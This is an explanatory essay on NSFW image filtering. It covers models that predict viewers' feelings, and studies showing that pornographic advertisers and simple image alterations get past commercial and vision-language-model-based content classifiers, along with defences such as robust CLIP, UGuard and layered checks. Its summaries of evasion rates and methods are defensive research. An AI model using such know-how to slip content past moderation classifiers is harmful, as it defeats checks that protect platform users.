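For an NSFW filter, the most serious gap is that none of the three sets has a label for sexual arousal, even though IAPS includes nudes. (LAI-GAI has "craving", but defines it in terms of food.) Nowicki and colleagues mention a picture of two nude men that raters scored high for surprise, and suggest that this was partly because the raters had no more suitable label. Valence and emotional arousal can't substitute for such a label, because a pleasant, exciting picture could be erotic or could show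 a ski jump. The benchmark by She and colleagues excludes NSFW pictures. Apart from EmoNet, the models that predict viewers' feelings have therefore had little testing on NSFW pictures.

### Networks that never learned about feelings

Psychologists disagree about how much of an emotional reaction to a picture comes from seeing it, and how much from bodily changes and conscious thought. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025) studied this question using neural networks that have neither bodies nor feelings. The survey centred on 72 networks trained only to recognise objects, and used OASIS, a set of 900 pictures of people, animals, objects and landscapes.

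They left each network as it was and fitted only a final weighted sum, as in the formula above. They fitted the weights on 899 pictures, predicted the rating of the one left out, and repeated this for every picture. The predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.69 for emotional arousal, 0.66 for valence and 0.75 for beauty. To see how good that is, they squared each correlation and divided by the square of the agreement between two halves of the raters. For emotional arousal:

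0.688² / 0.963² = 0.51

So the typical network explained about half of the variation that any model could explain. Across all the ratings, including those of a second picture set rated for beauty, the best purely visual network reached 73% and the best version of CLIP reached 87%. CLIP may have done better because it learned from captions, which can describe feelings, as in "a picture of a beautiful sunset".

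The same designs with random, untrained weights did far worse. When Conwell and colleagues compared networks trained on 24 visual tasks, those trained to recognise objects or scenes made the best predictions. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* also studies emotion in networks trained only to recognise objects. It cites earlier evidence that people of different cultures and levels of education report similar feelings about such pictures, which would help explain why a network can predict those feelings.

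These networks predicted emotional arousal better than the vision-language models did, at 0.69 against 0.52, though the comparison is loose because the picture sets differ. Conwell and colleagues' final step learned from 899 rated examples, whereas the vision-language models got a one-sentence definition. Asking a model for a rating may therefore understate how much a fitted model could predict.

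Individual viewers' ratings are much harder to predict than average ratings. When the researchers refitted the weights for each respondent, the average correlation fell to about 0.40 for valence and 0.38 for emotional arousal. For beauty, individual correlations ranged from 0.67 for the most predictable person to −0.08 for the least.

How well a viewer's response can be predicted also depends on the kind of picture. In OASIS, landscapes were the easiest category, at 0.76, and pictures of people the hardest, at 0.61. In the second set, beauty ratings were least predictable for art. Mai, Nguyen and Takeda (2026) argue in *Beyond Vision-Language Models* that a painting's emotional effect depends on colour, brushwork and composition as well as on what it depicts. They found that vision-language models asked directly were only modestly accurate on artworks, and that a model linking such features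 to emotions did better. Nude paintings would presumably be hard for a response filter, as they are for a nudity detector.

### Are these really two kinds of classifier?

If an object recogniser with one extra layer can predict feelings, a nudity detector and a model of viewers' feelings could share everything except that layer. They would then share many mistakes too. In the example with blood, babies and beaches, if the network gives a puddle of red paint a score of 0.8 for blood, that error carries over into the predicted valence, which is 2.6.

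The last layer still matters. Suppose a network scores bare skin, a clinical setting and a sexualised pose, each from 0 to 1. A nudity detector uses only the bare skin score. A model fitted to viewers' ratings of sexual interest might weight the three scores by 3, −3 and 4 respectively and add a constant of 2.

| Picture | Bare skin | Clinical setting | Sexualised pose | Nudity score | Predicted sexual interest |
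|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast examination | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Clothed model in a sexualised pose | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 6.2 |

The two classifiers rank the pictures in opposite orders, although they receive the same measurements. Kohut's students did something similar when they judged content separately from their feelings. However, the numbers in the table are invented, and the studies above did not compare medical with erotic nudity, so it is unknown whether a real model would learn such weights.

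Predicting feelings from pixels also faces a theoretical objection. *Seeing Through Feeling*, a review of research on emotion and vision, describes the theory of constructed emotion, in which the brain creates a feeling by combining what it sees with signals from the body, the situation and past experience, so a picture does not trigger a fixed feeling. Conwell and colleagues' results don't refute this theory, because averaging over many raters cancels out much of the difference between individuals, and the raters all view the picture in much the same situation.

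The theory fits the phrase "not safe for work" rather well, because the embarrassment an explicit photograph causes depends almost entirely on who else is in the room. A model that receives only the picture must predict the same embarrassment whether the viewer is at home or in a meeting.

### Fooling a model of feelings

A model that predicts viewers' feelings computes its output from pixel values, so the gradient methods that make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon apply to it too. Published tests are scarce, but *EmoCAM* (2024), an analysis of what EmoNet's outputs depend on, describes one. The researchers had noticed that EmoNet associates sports equipment with excitement, and they pasted a rugby ball over one person's head in a picture that it had labelled "joy" with 92.9% probability. The probability of "excitement" rose from 1.8% to 66.1%, and that of "joy" fell to 30.2%.

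This was a visible change to one picture, chosen to illustrate a known association, so it doesn't show how often EmoNet fails. The error is more like one caused by a shortcut, such as using water to recognise ships, than the one caused by the static on the panda.

EmoNet may not have been wrong. The test only compared its two predictions with each other, and a person with a ball for a head might affect viewers differently. A visible change usually leaves an object's original label correct, but it can change what viewers feel, so testing a model of feelings requires new ratings. If the change is too faint to notice, viewers' feelings should stay roughly the same, and a large jump in the prediction would be a clear mistake. A convincing test would calculate such faint perturbations and also ask people to rate the altered pictures.

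A website can't measure its visitors' arousal, so a filter based on response would have to rely on a model's prediction, which is another proxy. This weakens one of the main attractions of filtering by response. Tumblr's porn bots got round a rule against nudity, but they could not obey a rule against arousing pictures without giving up the effect they wanted. With a filter that relies on predictions, their operators would have every reason to look for arousing pictures that the model wrongly predicts are not arousing.

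### Knowing it is paint

A viewer who thinks a picture shows blood can look again, notice the paint tin, and realize the red liquid is paint, but may still feel queasy. A model that predicted queasiness would then be right, even if it did so because it misclassified the paint as blood.

Other viewers feel the alarm only for a moment, so the correct answer depends on when somebody asks them. A picture set that stores one average rating per scale can't separate a first reaction from a settled one.

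Brain research gives some reason to think that the first reaction comes quickly. Kragel and colleagues scanned 18 people while they looked at 112 pictures for four seconds each. According to CU Boulder, different emotions went with different patterns of activity in the visual cortex. The researchers concluded that the brain starts to process a picture's emotional meaning very early. Their experiment did not address how long a feeling lasts after a correction.

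A filter's designer would have to decide which reaction to predict. The viewer's reaction in the first second matters most for a picture on an office screen, such as the hallway with the misleading lamp. A museum deciding whether to put a warning beside a photograph would be more interested in how visitors respond after reading the caption.

### Whose response counts?

The case for filtering by response is that many users want to avoid pictures that upset them and seldom care which category those pictures belong to. In principle, such a filter would allow the breast examination and most museum nudes while blocking the sexualised pose. Mazeika and colleagues make a related argument about video recommendations. Companies choose videos by engagement and watch time because these are easy to measure, but this can favour videos that make people envious or angry. An estimate of how viewers feel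 would at least approximate what matters to them.

Viewers can react very differently to the same picture, and an average rating doesn't show this. Suppose 80% of people rate a picture 1 out of 9 for disgust and 20% rate it 9. The average is 2.6. A second picture that everybody rates 3 has a higher average, so a filter based on averages would hide the second picture before the first, even though nobody finds the second very disgusting.

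Acting on the 20% is not obviously better. They might be people with a needle phobia looking at a picture of a vaccination, or people disgusted by a picture of two men kissing. The two groups' ratings could be identical. Deciding that the first group deserves protection and the second doesn't is a moral judgement that can't be derived from any model of feelings. Such judgements are visible in a written content rule, but in a response filter they are partly hidden in the choice of annotators.

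War photographs are difficult to filter even when raters agree, because people can be upset by a picture and still think, on reflection, that they should have seen it. The 1972 photograph of children running from a napalm attack in Vietnam distresses almost everyone who sees it, which is a large part of why it was worth printing. A filter that predicted distress perfectly would hide the picture, while a less accurate one might let it through by chance. The pictures of corpses and a bloodied child that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to rate resemble much honest war reporting.

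An intimate photograph shared without the subject's consent may give its viewers only pleasure, and a model that predicts viewers' feelings does not predict the subject's.

These objections are decisive against removing pictures from a whole website because a model predicts that the average viewer will dislike them, but they are weaker against more limited uses.

### Personal settings, several audiences and a second signal

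A personal setting hides a picture only from the user who asked for it, so one person's disgust at a kiss doesn't affect what others see, and a reader who wants to see war photographs can leave them visible. But individual reactions are hard to predict accurately. Conwell and colleagues had about 225 ratings from each respondent and still reached correlations of only about 0.4. They also found that people whose tastes differed most from the group's were harder to predict, and those people would gain most from a personal setting. Describing the user to a vision-language model does not look like a substitute for the user's own ratings, given the weak results with rater descriptions. The company would also have a record of what arouses or disgusts each customer.

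A cruder setting avoids much of this. Users could tick "blood", "needles" or "nudity", and a content detector would look for images that show them. Each person would choose content that predicts their own feelings well, which is easier than finding content that predicts everyone's.

A website could also predict how responses will be distributed, as Mazeika and colleagues' models do. They measure the spread of emotions with

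number of emotions = *e*^(−Σ yₖ log yₖ)

where yₖ is the share of the response that goes to emotion k. A picture that produces half disgust and half amusement gets a value of 2, and one that produces 90% disgust and 10% amusement gets 1.4. A high value is a warning that the average conceals a disagreement. With enough ratings, a site could make separate predictions for several audiences, such as parents of small children and people who have survived violence, and show each a different selection. Thirteen annotators per video are far too few to divide up like that. Separate predictions would also leave the site to decide what to do with a picture on a page that all the audiences share.

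The most practical reply is to treat predicted feeling as one signal among several. If a content detector finds a corpse in a news organisation's picture and the model predicts strong distress, the site could blur the picture and let people click to see it. If the detector finds a bare breast in a clinical setting and the model predicts little reaction, the site could show the picture unblurred. The site would still remove a picture only if it broke a written rule about content or consent. If the model wrongly predicted distress, viewers would have to click to see the picture, but the photographer could still reach them.

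A content score and a prediction of viewers' distress are less useful as checks on each other if they come from the same network. If the network misclassifies paint as blood, both scores rise together, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Captions, the identity of the person posting and complaints from people who have seen the picture are better checks because they don't depend on that network's analysis of the pixels.

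## How detectors hold up on altered images, and what the defences repair

### Advertisements found in the wild

Advertisers of pornographic websites were getting pictures past commercial filters years ago, using cruder changes than finely calculated adversarial noise. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) searched about four million images from two Chinese platforms, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo, and found 4,353 sexual advertisements that at least one of four widely used detectors missed. The distortions were visible, but the pictures were still recognisably sexual.

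To find these advertisements, the researchers wrote a program that looked for two features an advertiser has to keep: a link, account name or code to scan, and enough visible sexual content to attract customers. The program kept only pictures with text or a code, then located each person in them and checked each one separately, so that distortion elsewhere in the picture mattered less. On 500 pictures that the team had labelled by hand, it caught 212 of 250 such advertisements and wrongly flagged 21 other pictures, including athletes and comics.

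The detectors from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai each caught between 28.5% and 39.7% of the 4,353 pictures, and 35.6% got past all four. These figures understate how well the detectors worked, because the collection contained no pictures that all four caught. If the platforms had held another 4,353 advertisements that every detector caught, the share that got past all four would have been 17.8%.

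Yuan and colleagues also looked for invisible perturbations and found none. To check that their program could detect them, they made 200 such pictures to fool Yahoo's detector, and the program caught 196. Advertisers probably didn't need invisible changes, because their customers don't mind a damaged picture as long as it is still sexual and they can read the contact details. This allows far more changes than a limit of a few steps per pixel value does, and advertisers can try them without computing gradients or having a copy of the detector.

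An invisible perturbation changes neither what a picture shows nor how viewers respond to it, but a visible distortion can change the content without removing the response. The advertisers' customers can fill in from experience what they no longer see clearly, while a detector scores only the patterns that remain. Some alterations remove part of what a content rule forbids, so a detector that passes the picture may be right about what it shows, even though the sexual effect survives. Most of the advertisers' pictures still showed banned content, so the detectors had misclassified them. But the advertisers wanted the response, and they gave up as much of the depicted content as they could without losing it.

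Nobody measured viewers' sexual response to the pictures. Yuan and colleagues inferred the sexual appeal from the advertisers' purpose, and the only other evidence is that advertisers kept using the pictures, one of which appeared 4,171 times. The problem may also have been mostly limited to China, since China bans such material outright and platforms there remove it constantly. A smaller search of 80,000 images on Twitter found six examples.

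### Three commercial services in 2026

Detectors have changed a good deal since then. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) used about 600,000 queries to test three current services: Google's SafeSearch, Amazon's Rekognition and OpenAI's omni-moderation, a free service built on GPT-4o. They altered images in seven simple ways that require no knowledge of the service. Three of these alterations are fixed, and the other four can be made stronger or weaker.

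They counted an attack as successful only if the service had flagged the original picture:

success rate = pictures flagged before but not after / pictures flagged before

This separates robustness from ordinary accuracy, but a website's owner cares about the total number of misses. The table gives that total for 1,000 pornographic pictures under the most damaging of the fixed alterations. The total includes the pictures a service missed before they were altered, on the assumption that it still misses them afterwards.

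| Service | Missed before alteration | Success rate of the alteration | Newly missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 38 | 43.97% | 423 | 461 |
| Google | 15 | 6.29% | 62 | 77 |
| OpenAI | 88 | 8.11% | 74 | 162 |

The alteration succeeded about equally often against Google's and OpenAI's services, but OpenAI's missed twice as many pictures in total. Amazon's did far worse, even though the researchers counted any warning label from it as a flag. Amazon's weakness seems specific to this alteration, since neither of the other two fixed alterations succeeded more than 4.2% of the time against any service.

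Alterations of adjustable strength are harder to compare, because a strong enough one destroys the picture. Alecci and colleagues therefore limited how far an altered picture could differ from the original. At one intermediate limit, a single alteration got 45.5% of the flagged pictures past Amazon's service, 31.7% past Google's and 30.4% past OpenAI's. They measured similarity with a formula and did not ask viewers to rate the results, so it is unknown how many of these pictures would have kept their effect on a person.

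The wider tests covered only OpenAI's service. The fixed alteration from the table succeeded on 34.7% of flagged pictures from the sexual, violent and self-harm categories of UnsafeBench, and on 21.5% of those from a meme collection. Averaged over all seven alterations, self-harm pictures evaded detection most often and, at most similarity levels, violent ones did so least often.

Some of those successful attacks may have corrected a mistake by the service. If it flags a harmless beach photograph and then passes the altered copy, the audit counts a successful attack even though the second answer is correct. This can hardly matter for a collection of pornography, but it could inflate the other figures. OpenAI's service flagged 704 of the 3,010 UnsafeBench pictures, and the researchers chose not to check those flags against the collection's labels, which they considered unreliable.

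Alecci and colleagues say that cost kept them from testing all three services on every kind of harm. They did not test open models such as LlavaGuard, and they warn against applying their rates to other systems or to unsafe images in general. The results on pornographic pictures are enough to support their main conclusion that building a detector on a large, modern model does not make it safe to use as a website's only check.

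### An encoder trained to hold still

Many detectors start from CLIP's image embeddings, so a perturbation that moves the embedding can fool any of them. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, worked on the embedding itself. They took CLIP's image network, φ₀, and trained a copy of it, φ, to give nearly the same embedding as the original even when someone perturbs the picture:

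minimise over φ: the average, over all pictures x, of the maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

This is adversarial training that uses a distance between embeddings instead of the loss on a label. The training pictures, which came from ImageNet, need no labels and don't have to include pornography.

The detector uses the encoder to compare each new picture with 1,500 reference pictures, 500 each from the classes "neutral", "sexy" and "porn", and gives the new picture the class of its closest match. "Porn" counts as unsafe, and "sexy" is an in-between class for doubtful cases. The simulated attacker knew the encoder but not the reference pictures, and tried to make unsafe pictures pass as neutral.

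| Encoder | Unsafe pictures caught | Unsafe pictures caught under attack | Safe pictures classed as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.2% | 75.0% | 7.2% |

The robust encoder still detected three quarters of the attacked pictures, although the perturbations were up to twice as large as those in its training. But it also raised the false positive rate from 4.0% to 7.2%, which would add almost 32,000 wrong flags on a site with 990,000 harmless pictures.

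The robust encoder corrects only misreadings caused by faint perturbations. The advertisers' distortions were far larger, and Yuan and colleagues expected existing defences against adversarial examples to do even worse on them. The robust encoder also can't change what the original encoder measures, because it is trained to reproduce that encoder's output. If ordinary CLIP places an image of a breast examination close to pornography, the robust copy learns to do the same, even when the image is attacked.

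Robust training apparently brought the encoder's measure of similarity closer to people's judgments. When people chose which of two pictures looked more like a third, the robust encoder matched their choice 90.6% of the time and the ordinary one 87.2%. But people were judging appearance, such as pose, colour and the number of objects, and two photographs can look much alike and still affect a viewer differently.

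### Covering part of the picture

A website can also show a picture with the offending part covered. Bethany, Seong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Targeted Obfuscation of Adversarial Unsafe Images*, built UGuard, which first tries to undo any perturbation. It splits the picture into smooth areas and fine detail, then rebuilds the fine detail from patterns learned from clean pictures. An adversarially trained classifier then checks the result.

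If the classifier finds the picture unsafe, UGuard divides it into about 30 patches and uses a heat map to pick those that contributed most to the verdict. With eight patches there are 2⁸, or 256, combinations to cover. The program tries them all and gives each version a score:

score = probability of "unsafe" + share of the picture covered + 1 if the classifier still says "unsafe"

UGuard picks the version with the lowest score. Suppose one version covers 10% of the picture and leaves a probability of 0.6, so the verdict is still "unsafe". It scores 1.70. A second version covers 25%, leaves 0.1 and scores 0.35, and a third covers 60%, leaves 0.02 and scores 0.62. UGuard picks the second. If no combination is enough, it enlarges the covered area step by step, up to a limit.

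UGuard detected 88% of perturbed sexual pictures, while five existing detectors averaged about 45% on pictures perturbed with the same method. The comparison favours UGuard because it had been trained on that method, and the tests of the existing detectors used only 50 pictures. UGuard still detected 84% under a strong attack that was new to it. Covering parts of the pictures then changed the classification of 97% of sexual pictures, with an average of 27% of the picture's area covered.

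Bethany and colleagues also ran the system on 510 sexual pictures from an online forum and judged that it had made 445 of them safe. They had already excluded pictures that the classifier missed, and they were the only judges, so this is weak evidence about what other viewers would find acceptable. In a separate survey, 100 people on average found a partly covered picture more informative and more satisfying than a fully obscured one.

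The rebuilding step corrects misreadings. Covering makes a wrong flag less harmful, because viewers still see most of the picture, and it can soften their response to a picture that really is explicit. But the classifier still selects what to cover based on what the picture shows. It would probably hide the breast in the medical photograph, which a student needs to see, and it would have nothing to cover in the clothed pose. The researchers say that UGuard suits pictures where a distinct region is the problem, and may not work for images such as hateful memes, whose meaning comes from text and image together.

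### Several checks instead of one

Alecci and colleagues recommend combining several checks. One way is to flag a picture if any check flags it, which catches more violations but also includes every check's false alarms. Croce and colleagues tried this with their robust encoder and a detector that LAION-5B's developers had used to clean it, leaving out the in-between class for this test.

| System | Unsafe pictures caught | Unsafe pictures caught under attack | Safe pictures wrongly flagged |
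|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 99.6% | 28.2% | 1.8% |
| Robust CLIP | 98.4% | 82.8% | 7.8% |
| Both | 99.8% | 91.0% | 10.4% |

The value of the second check depends on how often people attack. On a site with a million pictures, 10,000 of which break its rules, adding the robust encoder to LAION's detector produces about 85,000 extra wrong flags. If nobody perturbs anything, the site catches 20 more violations. If posters perturb one violating picture in a hundred, it catches about 83 more, and if they perturb all of them, 6,280 more. Yuan and colleagues found no invisible perturbations among four million images, so a site that faced only ordinary posters would gain very little from the second check.

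The other way is to run a fast check first and send only suspicious items to one that needs more computation. *UNIVID* (2026) describes such a system on a video platform, where running a commercial vision-language model on all traffic would cost too much. A fast filter screens the videos, and then two specially trained versions of a vision-language model help decide. The model also describes each video in words, which gives moderators readable evidence of a violation. Such a system reduces wrong flags, but the later stages can't catch violations that the first one misses. In *UNIVID*, the fast filter uses embeddings from the same model as the later stage, so the two may make the same mistakes.

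Evidence from outside the picture avoids that problem. In the largest advertising campaign that Yuan and colleagues found, 1,238 of the 1,325 pictures were variants of a single image. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 accounts that had posted advertisements on its platform. A check for mass posting works even if the detector misclassifies every picture. It also partly makes up for measuring the wrong thing, as it would have with Tumblr's porn bots.

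### Sending doubtful pictures to people

A filter with two thresholds can act on high scores, ignore low ones and send everything in between to a moderator, which is a practical form of Armstrong's "don't know". This works for borderline images but poorly against perturbations, because an attacker pushes the score well past the middle range. When Croce and colleagues attacked ordinary CLIP, it classified only 6.8% of the unsafe pictures as in-between. It classified 89.0% as "neutral", so a site that sent only the in-between class to moderators would have missed those pictures.

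A vision-language model might instead flag cases where it lacks the information to decide. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,166 cases, each a picture with some text, and rules drawn from the policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. In 1,248 of the cases, the right answer depended on a missing fact about the audience or the purpose. The best of ten models scored 64.5 out of 100 (an F1 score averaged over the two possible answers) at telling these cases from the rest, while human experts scored 88.9. A site that relied on these models to flag such cases would often miss them. Spelling out the rules and how they interact changed the models' scores by between −3.8 and +5.5 points.

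Similarity to earlier violations may be a better way to choose which posts moderators review. Majumdar and colleagues collected the 1,000 unlabelled Bluesky posts that most resembled posts the platform had already labelled. Annotators judged 34.6% of them unsafe, nearly 13 times the rate among random posts. This method might also miss a picture altered enough to change its embedding.

Moderators can correct both failures. They can recognise the paint as paint, and they can see that a photograph comes from a medical lecture if the site shows them the post and doesn't just ask whether there is a bare breast. But moderators get the hard cases, and they will disagree on those. Majumdar and colleagues' annotators agreed well on the whole set of posts, with a score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. When two of the researchers judged which of two models had decided better in cases where the models differed,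 their agreement was only 0.27. The work also harms the people who do it. Bethany and colleagues designed UGuard partly so that moderators and police investigators could examine a face or a room without having to look at the rest of the image.

### Appeals and filters that users choose

An appeal can supply information the detector lacked, such as the fact that a photograph illustrates a textbook. It can therefore correct a false positive whether the detector misread the picture or measured the wrong thing. In a sample of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, Majumdar and colleagues' annotators judged 16.3% to be safe, though the sample gave nine labels equal weight and so doesn't show the platform's overall error rate. An appeal form with no room for an explanation, like the one Emma Shapiro encountered at Meta, loses most of this benefit.

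Appeals don't correct false negatives, because nobody appeals when a picture stays up, so viewers have to report the images that detectors miss. These reports are also the closest most sites come to measuring the induced response, although hostile viewers can file them too.

Letting users choose their own filters helps only when the problem is that the site measures the wrong thing. With tick-box settings, the site no longer has to guess what an average viewer would mind, and users could also set their own threshold. A parent may accept many wrong flags in exchange for fewer misses, while an art student may prefer the reverse. These settings don't help when the detector misreads the picture. If a distorted advertisement gets a low score for nudity, it still reaches people who ticked "nudity".

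### Robustness and the wrong question

A classifier f is robust at a picture x if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every permitted perturbation δ

A detector can meet this condition even if f(x) was not a useful answer to begin with. If f detects nudity, a perfectly robust f will still flag the breast examination and leave the clothed pose unflagged after any change to the pixels within the limit. Robustness might even make such a detector worse at finding objectionable pictures over time, since posters who can no longer disguise nudity have more reason to get the same effect without it.

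Vision-language models are the best candidates for a counterexample, because they can take the audience and purpose into account. Lu and colleagues tested this by giving the models an audience (general or children) and a purpose (medical, educational, public safety or none in particular). The correct decision could change with these facts even when the picture and its text stayed the same.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best on individual decisions, with an average F1 of 67.1 out of 100. The stricter measure counts a case only if the model gets it right in every context tested. On that measure, the small open Qwen3-VL-8B scored highest among the models at 35.4%, while GPT-5.4 scored 30.0% and human experts 84.2%. Models can therefore use context to treat the same body differently in a medical setting, but these models did so unreliably. Newer ones may do better, and Song and colleagues' results with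 matched policies suggest that training aimed at the problem helps.

Of the nine models tested on individual rules, LlavaGuard was the best at recognising when a rule about visible content applied, with an F1 of 83.7. On rules about purpose, such as an exception for raising awareness, it scored 35.9, almost the lowest. Its safety training had made it good at finding forbidden content but not at recognising when that content was allowed.

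The claim that robustness leaves the second failure untouched therefore holds. Where the models did better than a plain nudity detector, they did so because they had extra information and a written rule, neither of which makes a model harder to fool by altering pixels. OpenAI's moderation service, built on a vision-language model, still let altered pornography through. Context also repairs only part of the second failure. Lu and colleagues' experts judged what platform policies allow, not what viewers would feel, so a model with a perfect score would allow the breast examination but also any clothed pose the policy permits, even if it made many viewers uneasy.

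A developer could combine the two repairs by giving a vision-language model both an encoder that is less affected by alterations to the picture and a description of the picture's purpose. Croce and colleagues note that an encoder trained by their method can replace ordinary CLIP inside such a model. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, the stated purpose was always true, so the results don't show how well the combined model would work when people lie about the purpose of a picture they post.
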